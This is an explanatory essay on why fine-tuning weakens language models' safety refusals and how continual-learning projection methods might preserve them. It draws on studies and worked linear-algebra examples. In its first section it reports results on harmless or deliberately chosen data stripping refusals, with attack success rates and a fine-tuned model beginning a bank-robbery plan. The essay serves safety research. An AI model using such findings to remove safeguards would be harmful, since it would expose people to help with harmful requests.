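# What continual learning predicts about preserving safety by constraining updates

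## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the loss of safety training

Before its release, a large language model learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and to refuse requests that could do harm. Many organizations then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on their own data. A clinic, for example, might fine-tune a chat model on its discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the same style.

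Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Some proposed remedies limit how fine-tuning can change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how to train one model on a sequence of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. Researchers in that field have tested such limits on other tasks for years, and their results give some grounds for predicting how well the limits will preserve safety.

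### How developers train refusals and measure them

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. The shorter dimension of the thin matrices is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

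Models also learn to refuse through training. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs, often adding a stage of training guided by human preferences. One pair might be a request for help robbing a bank and the answer "I can't help with that." *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used 5,000 such pairs and added 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, so that the model would not learn to refuse every prompt containing an alarming word.

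Two rates describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, usually as judged by a second model. A plain request with no trickery counts as an attack. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B complied with about 14 of 240 harmful requests, or 5.8%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, that the model refuses. The same model refused 12 of 250 such prompts, or 4.8%, but 72.4% of a harder set. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

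### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (October 2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After one pass through the Alpaca data, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

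Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. When asked how to rob a bank, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined. A version trained for 200 LoRA steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples began a numbered plan, while a version given the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, still declined.

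The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends heavily on the kind of data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models. Math problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although one model, OLMo-2-13B, became 23 to 35 points more compliant after the math. Fine-tuning on general instruction data usually erodes safety, but it is too strong to say that harmless fine-tuning does so in general.

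Even the math result depends on the starting model. Alssum and colleagues safety-trained LLaMA2-7B themselves, using the 10,000 examples described above, and its attack success rate was 66% after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Light safety training may be easier to undo than a large developer's more extensive training, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Studies that fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, a harmless dataset similar to Alpaca, found very different increases in attack success rate. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 3.2% to 9.8% after fine-tuning on 3,000 random Dolly examples. Cao and colleagues found a rise from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% across Dolly and two similar datasets. *When Safety Routing Breaks*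 (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 6.2% to 66.9% after full fine-tuning on only 100 Dolly examples. The training settings and test requests differed between the studies. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA can hide the problem when the dataset is small. With 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 75.4% after full fine-tuning and 2.4% after LoRA, but with 5,000 examples the LoRA rate reached 44.8%.

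In one study, the effect nearly vanished. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers. They continued for five passes because task accuracy was still rising. Harmful answers generally increased in the first pass or two and then declined, and both 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they had started. Some harmless replies were also counted as harmful. Models trained on multiple-choice questions replied to dangerous requests with a single letter, and the judge model marked many of those replies unsafe. A comparison between two protective methods is therefore worth little unless the same people ran both on the same model with the same judge.

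### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks lose other skills this way too. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier performance when a network trains on something new. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount that in 1986 researchers expected the loss to be mild because they thought the effects of many small weight changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed that the effects did not cancel out, even after a little new training.

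The reason is visible in a single training step. Write O(θ) for the model's loss (its error) on the old task at weights θ, and N(θ) for its loss on the new one. Training on the new task moves the weights by −η∇N, where ∇N is the gradient, the direction in which the new loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. To a first approximation, the old loss then changes by

−η ∇O · ∇N.

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss on the old task goes up. This effect of one task's training on another is called interference, and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to counter it because the old examples are no longer in the data. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if they are mixed together from the start, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

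Each restriction that protects a model's old behavior (stability) tends to reduce its ability to learn (plasticity). In the extreme case, a model whose weights never change can't forget anything, but it can't learn anything either. Stephen Grossberg named this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1982. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the corresponding trade-off between safety and new skills. These limits depend in part on how similar the datasets are.

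Three families of remedy matter here. Penalties charge the model for moving weights that the old task relied on. The best-known of them, elastic weight consolidation, replaces the new loss with

N(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is a weight's value before fine-tuning, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old task's outputs depend on it (from the Fisher information matrix), and λ sets the price. Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training, or has the model match its own earlier outputs on them, which requires that someone kept the examples. Projection leaves the new loss alone and edits the update: it works out which directions of weight change would disturb the old behavior and removes that part of each step. In the simplest versions, the trainer stores some old examples, computes their gradient, and trims the new gradient only when the two conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey of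 Continual Learning* (2023) points out that penalties and replay also end up bending the gradient, so the families are closer than they look. But a penalty is a price that a strong enough new gradient will pay, whereas projection is a ban. The attraction of a ban is obvious. The trouble is that a ban on more and more directions leaves fewer for later learning.

*LibContinual* (2025) divides continual learning methods into five families, one of which relies on the network's architecture. Such methods can give each task its own part of the network, but this is poorly suited to safety because a customer's model has to refuse harmful requests while it does the customer's job.

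### Safety as the old task

Alssum and colleagues explicitly treat preserving safety as a continual learning problem, in which safety training is task 1 and the customer's dataset is task 2. Fine-tuning should lower the loss on task 2 while keeping the loss on the safety examples about where it was. Additional customers, domains or yearly updates become tasks 3, 4 and so on, which is the setting that continual learning studies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had already named forgetting as one possible cause of the loss of safety training, along with a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Methods designed to prevent forgetting do reduce attack success after one round of fine-tuning, which gives some support to treating safety this way.

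It is a good mapping, but it fits loosely in several places, and each one affects what a projection method can promise.

Fine-tuning that weakens refusals does not make the model forget what harm is. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138 of them, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, it kept a median of only 38% of its former separation in the models whose refusals had weakened. A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Still, Guo and colleagues found related evidence: after a 100-example fine-tune had severely weakened a model's refusals,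 ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero. Fine-tuning seems to break the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it. This is partly encouraging for projection, because the link might be a small thing to protect, but it is also easy to disturb. A model that Guo and colleagues had trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% accuracy after 100 Alpaca examples, a much smaller change than the 69-point swing in refusals.

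An ordinary old task also has a limited range of inputs. A network that learned to recognize ten digits will see digits again, so a sample of the old data represents its future inputs. But safety has to hold for requests that nobody has written down yet, in any phrasing. A projection method estimates what to protect from a calibration set, a finite sample of safety prompts and responses, and may leave refusals unprotected for kinds of harm missing from the sample. This is a practical concern because fine-tuning damages some refusals more than others. Qi and colleagues found that refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, on both models and every harmless dataset they tried.

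Continual learning mostly scores methods by average accuracy. An average of 99% is excellent for recognizing digits but too low for safety if it means that a model gives real help with one in a hundred requests for a weapon. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore argues that fine-tuning should limit the rate of safety regressions instead of the mean safety loss. Small test sets make such rates hard to measure, because a model that fails on none of 240 harmful requests could still have a true failure rate above 1%. Bach and colleagues add that safety may be lost suddenly. They draw on earlier work in which researchers shifted a model's weights step by step, and safety held for a while and then collapsed. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, a small average drift does not show that the model is still safe, and the model has to stay within the safe region at every step.

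Preserving a model's old behavior also preserves its faults. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests before they did any training of their own. A projection method that perfectly preserved the model's behavior would leave that rate unchanged.

Forgetting in continual learning is accidental, but some people fine-tune a model specifically to remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues showed that data chosen for that purpose can do so cheaply. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service controls the training procedure and can apply projection to whatever a customer uploads, but anyone who holds the weights can train without it. Projection therefore protects at best against accidental loss of refusals, and perhaps against deliberate removal by some customers of a service.

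Researchers also disagree about why harmless data do the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists explanations including safety training that reaches only the first few words of an answer, a pull back toward pretraining, and too much similarity between the customer's data and the safety data. Projection works best if the damage occurs along directions that someone can identify in advance. But Guo and colleagues found that most of the damage remained when they used the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

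One experiment could test all of this. Researchers would fine-tune a safety-trained model on n datasets, one after another, under some constraint on the updates. After round n, they would measure how far the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate had moved from their starting values, and how well the model had learned the nth dataset compared with a copy fine-tuned without the constraint. If safety had fallen, they would check whether the updates had changed the model along the protected directions despite the constraint, or whether refusals had come to depend on different directions.

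## How projection keeps earlier behavior fixed

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, and projection is easiest to follow in a single layer. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by its weight matrix W to produce the output Wx. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the output on x changes by ΔWx. If ΔWx = 0 for an old input, the layer's output on that input doesn't change, however large ΔW is.

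Plenty of nonzero updates meet this condition. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the old inputs, which means a set of perpendicular vectors of length one that combine to give every old input. Multiplying a vector by UUᵀ keeps only the part that lies among the old inputs. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, keeps only the rest. For an old input there is no rest, so if the trainer multiplies each update by I − UUᵀ on its input side,

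ΔW(I − UUᵀ)x = ΔW(x − x) = 0.

The columns of U span the protected subspace. The directions perpendicular to all of them form the free subspace, or null space, where updates can't affect the old outputs.

Projection cuts the update on the input side because of the gradient's form. As Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) point out in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, the gradient for one training example is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from later layers, so every row is a multiple of the input x. A plain gradient step on a new input therefore changes the output on an old one by −ηδ(x_new · x_old), so the damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap.

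### A worked example

For example, a layer with three inputs and one output might have weights W = (1, 2, 0). The old inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) give outputs of 1 and 3. They span the plane of the first two coordinates, so multiplying by I − UUᵀ sets those coordinates to zero and keeps the third. A new input, (1, 1, 2), currently gives 3, but the trainer wants 7.

Ordinary gradient descent moves W along (1, 1, 2). Adding two thirds of that vector brings the new output to 7, but it also changes the old outputs from 1 and 3 to about 1.67 and 4.33. Projection keeps only the (0, 0, 2) part of the vector. Adding that part once gives W = (1, 2, 2), so the new output is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and the old outputs are still 1 and 3.

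At the same step size, the projected step moves the new output only two thirds as far, because the usable part holds 4 of the new input's 6 units of squared length. For some other inputs, the output can't change at all. The input (2, 3, 0) lies in the protected plane because it equals three times the second old input minus the first, so fixing those two outputs also fixes its output at 8. The same holds for every linear combination of the stored inputs, so the model can't learn new outputs for any of them.

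### Why the result holds for a whole network

A network stacks many such layers with nonlinear functions between them. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that the one-layer result extends to the whole network. The first layer receives the raw old data, which training can't alter. If its update is perpendicular to those data, its output on them stays the same, and the nonlinear function passes the same vector as before to the second layer. The second layer's update is perpendicular to that vector, so its output also stays the same, and so on up to the last layer. After one training step, the network gives its old outputs on the old data. The stored basis therefore remains correct, and the same argument applies to the next step.

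Nothing in this proof requires small steps. It does require an exact projection in every layer.

The argument still holds for models that use attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text, as long as training changes only the linear layers' weights. Attention is a fixed formula applied to the outputs of linear layers. But each position in a text sends its own vector into each layer, so U has to cover every position in a stored prompt. To preserve a refusal word for word, the trainer also has to store the vectors for the words of the refusal, because the model produces each word from the ones before it. A request that wasn't stored keeps its old output if its vectors lie inside the protected subspace at every layer. If a vector lies partly outside the subspace, the update can change how the layer transforms the outside part.

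Protecting only the last few layers wouldn't work, because changes to the earlier layers would alter their inputs. *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, by Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues (2020), describes a related problem. They gave each task its own subspace at the second-to-last layer, perpendicular to all the others, which made the gradients of different tasks perpendicular there. But the gradients became less and less perpendicular as they passed back through earlier layers, so the tasks still interfered. To prevent this, they kept every weight matrix orthonormal throughout training so that it preserved angles. That would be hard to impose on an already trained language model.

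### Estimating the protected subspace from inputs

The free direction is obvious in three dimensions, but a real layer may have thousands of input dimensions, and the trainer has to estimate the protected subspace from data.

Orthogonal Weight Modification (OWM), from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, stores one square matrix per layer. If the columns of A are all the old inputs to that layer, the matrix is

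P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where α is a small positive constant. The first task trains normally. When a task ends, the trainer runs its data through the network again, averages the layer's inputs over each batch to get a vector x̄, and updates

P ← P − Px̄x̄ᵀP / (1 + x̄ᵀPx̄).

This running version starts from I/α, so it differs from the formula above by a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. From the second task on, the trainer multiplies each weight update by P before applying it. The trainer doesn't need to keep the old inputs.

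The constant α keeps the matrix inverse numerically stable, but it also lets through a small part of the updates that the projection is meant to block. Along a direction in which the old inputs have a total squared length of s, a fraction α/(s + α) of the update gets through. In the worked example, s is 2.62 along the old inputs' main direction and 0.38 along the other, so α = 0.01 lets through 0.4% of the update along the first and 2.6% along the second.

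The batch averages are a bigger worry. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) average to (1, ½, 0). The weight change (1, −2, 0) is perpendicular to that average, but it changes the outputs for the two inputs by +1 and −1. Differences between the averages of many batches cover the missing directions, but only weakly. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports a problem in OWM's mathematical derivation and a modified method with higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found α hard to tune for each layer.

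The two methods from 2021 use singular value decomposition (SVD) instead. This standard factorization turns a set of vectors into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the set's total squared length (its energy) lies along each. The two old inputs have a total energy of 3. The top direction, roughly (0.85, 0.53, 0), holds 87% of it. The second direction also lies in the plane of the two inputs and holds the other 13%, so the third holds none.

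In a real layer, almost every direction holds a little energy, so a strict null space may not exist. The trainer therefore sets an energy threshold, such as 95%, and protects the fewest top-ranked directions that together reach it. In the example, a 95% threshold protects both directions, but an 85% threshold protects only the first, so updates along the second can alter the old outputs.

The threshold applies to the stored inputs as a group. In the 85% case, the one protected direction covers 95% of the energy of (1, 1, 0) but only 72% of the energy of (1, 0, 0). An unusual prompt in a calibration set could be poorly covered in the same way even though the set as a whole meets the threshold.

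Saha and colleagues' method, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), works in these steps:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
2. Run a random sample of its examples through the network and collect the input vectors at each layer.
3. Apply SVD to each layer's collection and store the top directions, up to the energy threshold, as the columns of a matrix M.
4. On the next task, replace each gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.
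5. When that task ends, collect its input vectors, subtract the part that M already covers, apply SVD to the remainder, and add columns to M until the old and new columns together reach the threshold on the new task's inputs.

In a small network for recognizing digits, the threshold was 95% in the first layer and 99% in the others. M only grows. Storing a basis of 500 directions for a layer with 4,096 inputs takes about 2 million numbers, and the trainer can delete the examples.

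Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, stores a summary of all the old inputs to a layer and computes the free directions from it. If those inputs are the n rows of X, the summary is the matrix XᵀX/n, which they call the uncentered feature covariance. It has the same null space as X, because the squared length of Xv equals vᵀXᵀXv, so any direction v with XᵀXv = 0 also has Xv = 0. The summary stays the same size however many tasks there are. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it is as large as the weight matrix.

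After each task, the trainer averages the new inputs into the summary and applies SVD. The free subspace consists of every direction whose singular value is at most *a* times the smallest one, with *a* set to 10 or 30 in the main tests. A larger *a* leaves more room for new learning but causes more forgetting. On each new task, the trainer computes an update with the optimizer Adam and keeps only the part inside the free subspace. Wang and colleagues used energy only as a check afterwards, and in the layers they plotted, the free directions held less than 5% of the total.

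The averaging could weaken the protection of safety behavior because it weights each task by its number of examples. If a safety set of 1,000 examples comes first and a fine-tuning set of 999,000 comes second, the safety examples supply only 0.1% of the summary that governs the third round. Directions that only the safety examples use could then seem almost empty. GPM avoids this because it never drops a stored direction, and a trainer using Adam-NSCL could avoid it by weighting the safety set more heavily.

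Researchers have kept developing this approach, for example by adding self-supervision in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025).

### Protecting output gradients instead

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD), from Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, treats all the network's weights as one long vector. When a task ends, the trainer takes a sample of its examples. For each one, they compute the gradient of the network's raw score for the correct answer with respect to all the weights. This is the direction in which the score changes fastest. The trainer makes these gradients perpendicular to one another with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new vector its overlap with the earlier ones, and stores the resulting vectors v₁, v₂, and so on. During the next task, each new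 gradient g becomes

g − Σᵢ (g · vᵢ / vᵢ · vᵢ) vᵢ.

Farajtabar and colleagues prove that a small enough step against this projected gradient still lowers the new loss, unless that gradient is zero. They store gradients of the scores rather than gradients of the loss, because the loss gradient is close to zero on examples the network has already learned well and would give little information about what to protect.

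The digit-recognition tests used 200 stored gradients. Each gradient contains one number for every weight in the model, so storing 200 of them for an 8-billion-parameter language model would take 1.6 trillion numbers.

OGD's guarantee is also weaker. A move perpendicular to a score's gradient leaves the score unchanged only to first order, so the error is negligible for tiny steps but grows with the square of the distance. For example, a two-layer linear network with one weight in each layer, a and b, outputs ab on the input 1. At a = b = 1 the gradient of the output is (1, 1), so OGD allows moves along (1, −1). Changing each weight by 0.1 in that direction lowers the output from 1 to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and changing each by 0.5 lowers it to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

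Small steps don't solve the problem, because the stored gradient goes out of date. Ten steps of 0.1, all perpendicular to the original gradient, still end at a = 2 and b = 0, where the output is zero. Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that once the old data are gone, nobody can recompute the gradients at the new weights, so the method relies on the old gradients staying roughly right near the old solution. They also found that large learning rates hurt performance.

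Projection methods based on the Fisher information matrix F are local in the same way. A small weight change Δ shifts the model's output probabilities by about ½ΔᵀFΔ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A change with FΔ = 0 therefore has little effect on the outputs close to the weights at which the trainer computed F, but this isn't guaranteed further away.

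Input-space projection avoids this error in the two-weight network, but it also prevents all learning there, because the one stored input spans each layer's one-dimensional input space. It rules out even a move to a = 2 and b = ½, which would have kept the output at exactly 1. Keeping every layer's output fixed is sufficient to preserve the network's behavior, but not necessary. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each independent stored input blocks 4,096 of the 16.8 million directions of weight change, one for each output, while a stored gradient blocks a single direction across the whole network.

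These differences shrink for linear regression, which amounts to a network with one linear layer. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) shows that all four methods then use the same projected update and differ mainly in how they approximate and store the projection. The gradient of a linear output with respect to the weights is the input, so it doesn't change as the weights change. The paper also describes how all four methods fail when no single setting of the weights solves both the old task and the new one. The model keeps solving the old task and never learns the new one, which is arguably the right way to fail when the goal is to preserve safety.

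### How ordinary training breaks the guarantee

Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square. It then moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because the rescaling differs across weights, it can turn a projected gradient back toward protected directions.

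Suppose the only old input is (1, 1, 1) and the projected gradient is (3, −1, −2), which is perpendicular to it. On Adam's first step, m/√v reduces to the sign of each entry, (1, −1, −1). This vector's dot product with the old input is −1, so the old output changes.

The remedy is to project the update after the optimizer has computed it, as Wang and colleagues do. Saha and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, where the order makes no difference. Switching GPM to Adam without also moving the projection loses the exact guarantee without raising an error.

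*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with partial projection, which removes only a fraction p of the gradient in protected directions. Both m and √v then shrink by the factor 1 − p in those directions, so dividing one by the other cancels the protection. The effective step size there grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). For p = ½, the formula predicts a factor of 2. The paper reports measured factors of 2.14 in a 256-million-parameter language model and 1.62 in a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The formula is approximate because Adam rescales individual weights, not arbitrary directions.

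Their repair sends the projected gradient into m and the original gradient into v. When they trained on eight text domains in sequence, the forgetting score was 12.6 without protection, 11.0 with the projected gradient in both averages, and 9.1 with the repair. When they kept m the same and changed only v, forgetting rose and fell with the effective step size, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The mechanism isn't the whole explanation, because under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no v, the benefit shrank but was still 0.9 points.

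The repair also failed in a harder test, in which the new gradients overlapped heavily with the protected directions. It scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 without protection. It worked, with a score of 9.4, only when projection weakened automatically as the overlap grew. For safety, this seems like the wrong time to weaken projection, because heavy overlap means that much of the new gradient lies along the directions the trainer meant to protect. Even the repaired version has no exact guarantee, because dividing by √v can still change the update's direction.

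Hu and colleagues include Adam-NSCL among the methods that nearly collapsed in this test. But they describe it as feeding projected gradients into Adam, whereas Wang and colleagues' original algorithm projects Adam's output. The result is a reason to be wary of projecting gradients before they reach Adam, but it isn't evidence against the original method.

Weight decay can also change a layer's outputs on old inputs. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight slightly in addition to applying the gradient update, and this includes the protected part of W. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.1, each layer's weights would lose about 2% of their size over 10,000 steps, and the layer's outputs on old inputs would shrink by the same proportion. The trainer can turn decay off or apply it only to the accumulated change ΔW. Shrinking ΔW doesn't affect the outputs on old inputs,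 because ΔWx is already zero for them.

The proof also assumes that only the projected matrices change. Normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale, usually have trained parameters too. If those change, the next layer receives different inputs even if every matrix update is exactly perpendicular. Wang and colleagues only penalized changes to these parameters, using elastic weight consolidation, so their experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions. Saha and colleagues learned them on the first task and reused them for all the others. They also left out bias terms, the constants that many layers add to their outputs. A trainer who wants to train biases can treat each one as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and project as usual. For a language model, the simplest option is to freeze the normalization parameters.

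Keeping earlier behavior fixed gets harder when the trainer changes something other than a layer's weights. In *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze an image model's weights and trained extra input vectors, called prompts, that the model reads alongside the image. The prompts pass through normalization and attention together with the old inputs, so the condition ΔWx = 0 no longer applies. Lu and colleagues had to derive two conditions for attention and add a penalty that keeps the distribution of the prompts steady.

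### Projection with LoRA

LoRA adds the product BA to a frozen weight matrix and normally trains both factors. The old outputs stay fixed if BAx = 0 for every old input x. The easiest way to ensure this is to keep every row of A inside the free subspace, because then Ax = 0 and B can take any value.

The trainer has to project the starting value of A as well as its updates, because LoRA usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. In the three-input example, suppose a rank-1 adapter starts with A = (1, 0, 1) and the trainer projects only the later changes to A. The old input (1, 0, 0) still gives Ax = 1, so when training raises B to 0.5, the old output moves by 0.5. Projecting the starting value turns it into (0, 0, 1), which gives Ax = 0 for the old input.

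InfLoRA (2024) fixes A before each new task and trains only B. To choose A, the trainer collects the new data's inputs to a layer, subtracts the part inside the old tasks' protected subspace, and applies SVD to what is left. The top r directions become the rows of A. These rows are perpendicular to the protected subspace, so the update stays out of it whichever optimizer trains B. They also come from the new data, so the adapter's few directions are ones the new task uses. In the worked example, A would be (0, 0, 1), and training B to 2 would give the same solution as before, W = (1, 2, 2).

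Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, use a similar design for image classifiers. Their frozen factor holds the directions with small singular values in the old inputs, and they train the other factor, V, starting from zero. These directions are only approximately free, so Pham and colleagues derive a limit on the leakage. For any stored input, the layer's output can move by at most

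ε₁ · ‖X‖ · ‖V‖,

where ε₁ sets the cutoff for a small singular value, ‖X‖ is the square root of the stored inputs' total energy, and ‖V‖ is the most that V can stretch a vector. Weight decay is useful here, because it keeps V small. But a hundred times as many stored inputs of similar size would make the limit ten times looser at the same ε₁. The limit also applies to one layer with its original inputs. In a deep network, leakage in early layers changes what later layers receive.

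O-LoRA, from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), is looser still. It gives each task a new adapter and freezes the earlier ones. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the aim as BᵢᵀBₜ = 0 for every earlier task i, which makes the columns of the new B perpendicular to those of all the earlier ones. Training only encourages this, by adding the sum of the squared entries of BᵢᵀBₜ to the loss, so O-LoRA is a penalty rather than a projection. *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) applies the same method to the speech recognition model Whisper.

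Even if the overlap fell to zero, the old outputs could still change. In the W + BA notation, the columns of B are the directions in which an adapter can move a layer's output. Making them perpendicular to the old adapters' columns ensures that the new adapter moves the output in different directions, but it still adds BₜAₜx to the output on an old input x. Applying the penalty to the rows of A, on the input side, would help more, but an earlier adapter of rank 8 has only eight such rows, and the old inputs may span hundreds of directions. A developer's safety training is also usually in the model's main weights, not in an adapter. Because O-LoRA makes new adapters perpendicular to earlier ones, anyone who wanted to protect that training with it would first have to build an adapter to represent the training.

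## How many tasks fit before free directions run out

A layer of input width d has d perpendicular directions, and later training can't use the protected ones. If each task protects r new directions, none are free after about d/r tasks. With d = 4,096 and r = 300, the first 13 tasks protect 3,900 directions. The 14th has only 196 left, and once the trainer protects those too, the layer can't learn anything else.

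Tasks usually share some directions, so the free ones last longer. If half of each later task's 300 directions are already in the protected subspace, the first task adds 300 and each later one adds 150, so the layer runs out of free directions at task 27 instead of task 14. But each later task then has to learn without half of the directions its inputs use.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) derive the same count formally in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, using a linear model in which each task's inputs cover r of the d directions. The gradients are multiples of the inputs, so training never changes the weights along a direction that no task has touched. As the model trains on each new task together with all the old ones, the untouched directions can only become fewer. They run out after ⌈d/r⌉ tasks (d/r rounded up), unless the tasks' subspaces happen to line up. The model replays old tasks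 and doesn't use projection, so the result doesn't show that learning stops. But the untouched directions are exactly the ones that a strict projection method would leave free, so the same count applies to that method.

If subspaces line up, the layer takes much longer to run out of free directions. Suppose there are 4,096 perpendicular features and each task uses 300 of them at random. After 14 tasks, about 1,400 features would still be free, and the expected number would fall below one only after about 110 tasks. But by task 15, about two thirds of a new task's features would already be off limits.

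The value of r also depends on the trainer's choices. With one input vector per position, 41 prompts of 100 positions each supply 4,100 vectors. These could be enough to span the whole layer, so protecting even a small calibration set exactly might leave no directions free. An energy threshold leaves some free. It also means a layer may never fill completely, because GPM at a 95% threshold adds no directions for a task once the stored ones hold 95% of its input energy. The leftover directions would be of little use, because if they hold 5% of an input's energy, a projected step moves the output only 5% as far as an ordinary step of the same size.

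Saha and colleagues measured how fast GPM uses up the free directions in small image-recognition networks. Five dissimilar datasets used up 78% of the directions, while 20 more closely related tasks from a single photo collection used up 76%. At constant rates, the directions would run out during the 7th dataset or the 27th task. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the network can't learn anything new after that. Learning probably suffers earlier. On the 20 related tasks, GPM forgot almost nothing but averaged 60.4% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for a network trained on all of them at once. Forgetting can't explain that gap, so GPM must have learned the new tasks less well. But joint training also benefits from seeing all the images together, and networks can lose plasticity over long sequences even without projection, so the constraint may not account for all nine points.

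*Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2025) describes a system designed to stay within the limit. It stores knowledge in vectors of 256 numbers, pushes new vectors to be perpendicular to frozen ones, and caps the total number of vectors so that no more than 256 are ever frozen.

The number of free directions doesn't determine whether a model can learn a particular task. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (2026) withdraws an earlier capacity threshold and gives a small example of why counting dimensions wouldn't repair it. A model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and training may change only x, so there is one free direction whatever the new task is. If the new task's loss is ((x − 1)² + y²)/2, moving x to 1 solves it. If the loss is (x² + (y − 1)²)/2, it can't fall below ½ because y is stuck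 at 0.

### When a new task uses the old directions

Free directions help with a new task only if that task's inputs use them. *TRGP* (Trust Region Gradient Projection; Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two extreme cases.

If the new inputs are perpendicular to all the old ones, projection removes nothing from the gradient, so the model learns the new task at full speed without disturbing the old one.

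In the opposite case, the new task has the same inputs as the old one with their signs reversed, and the same labels. Both sets of inputs span the same subspace, so the new gradient lies entirely inside it. Projection removes the whole gradient and the weights never change, even though reversing their signs, from W to −W, would solve the new task.

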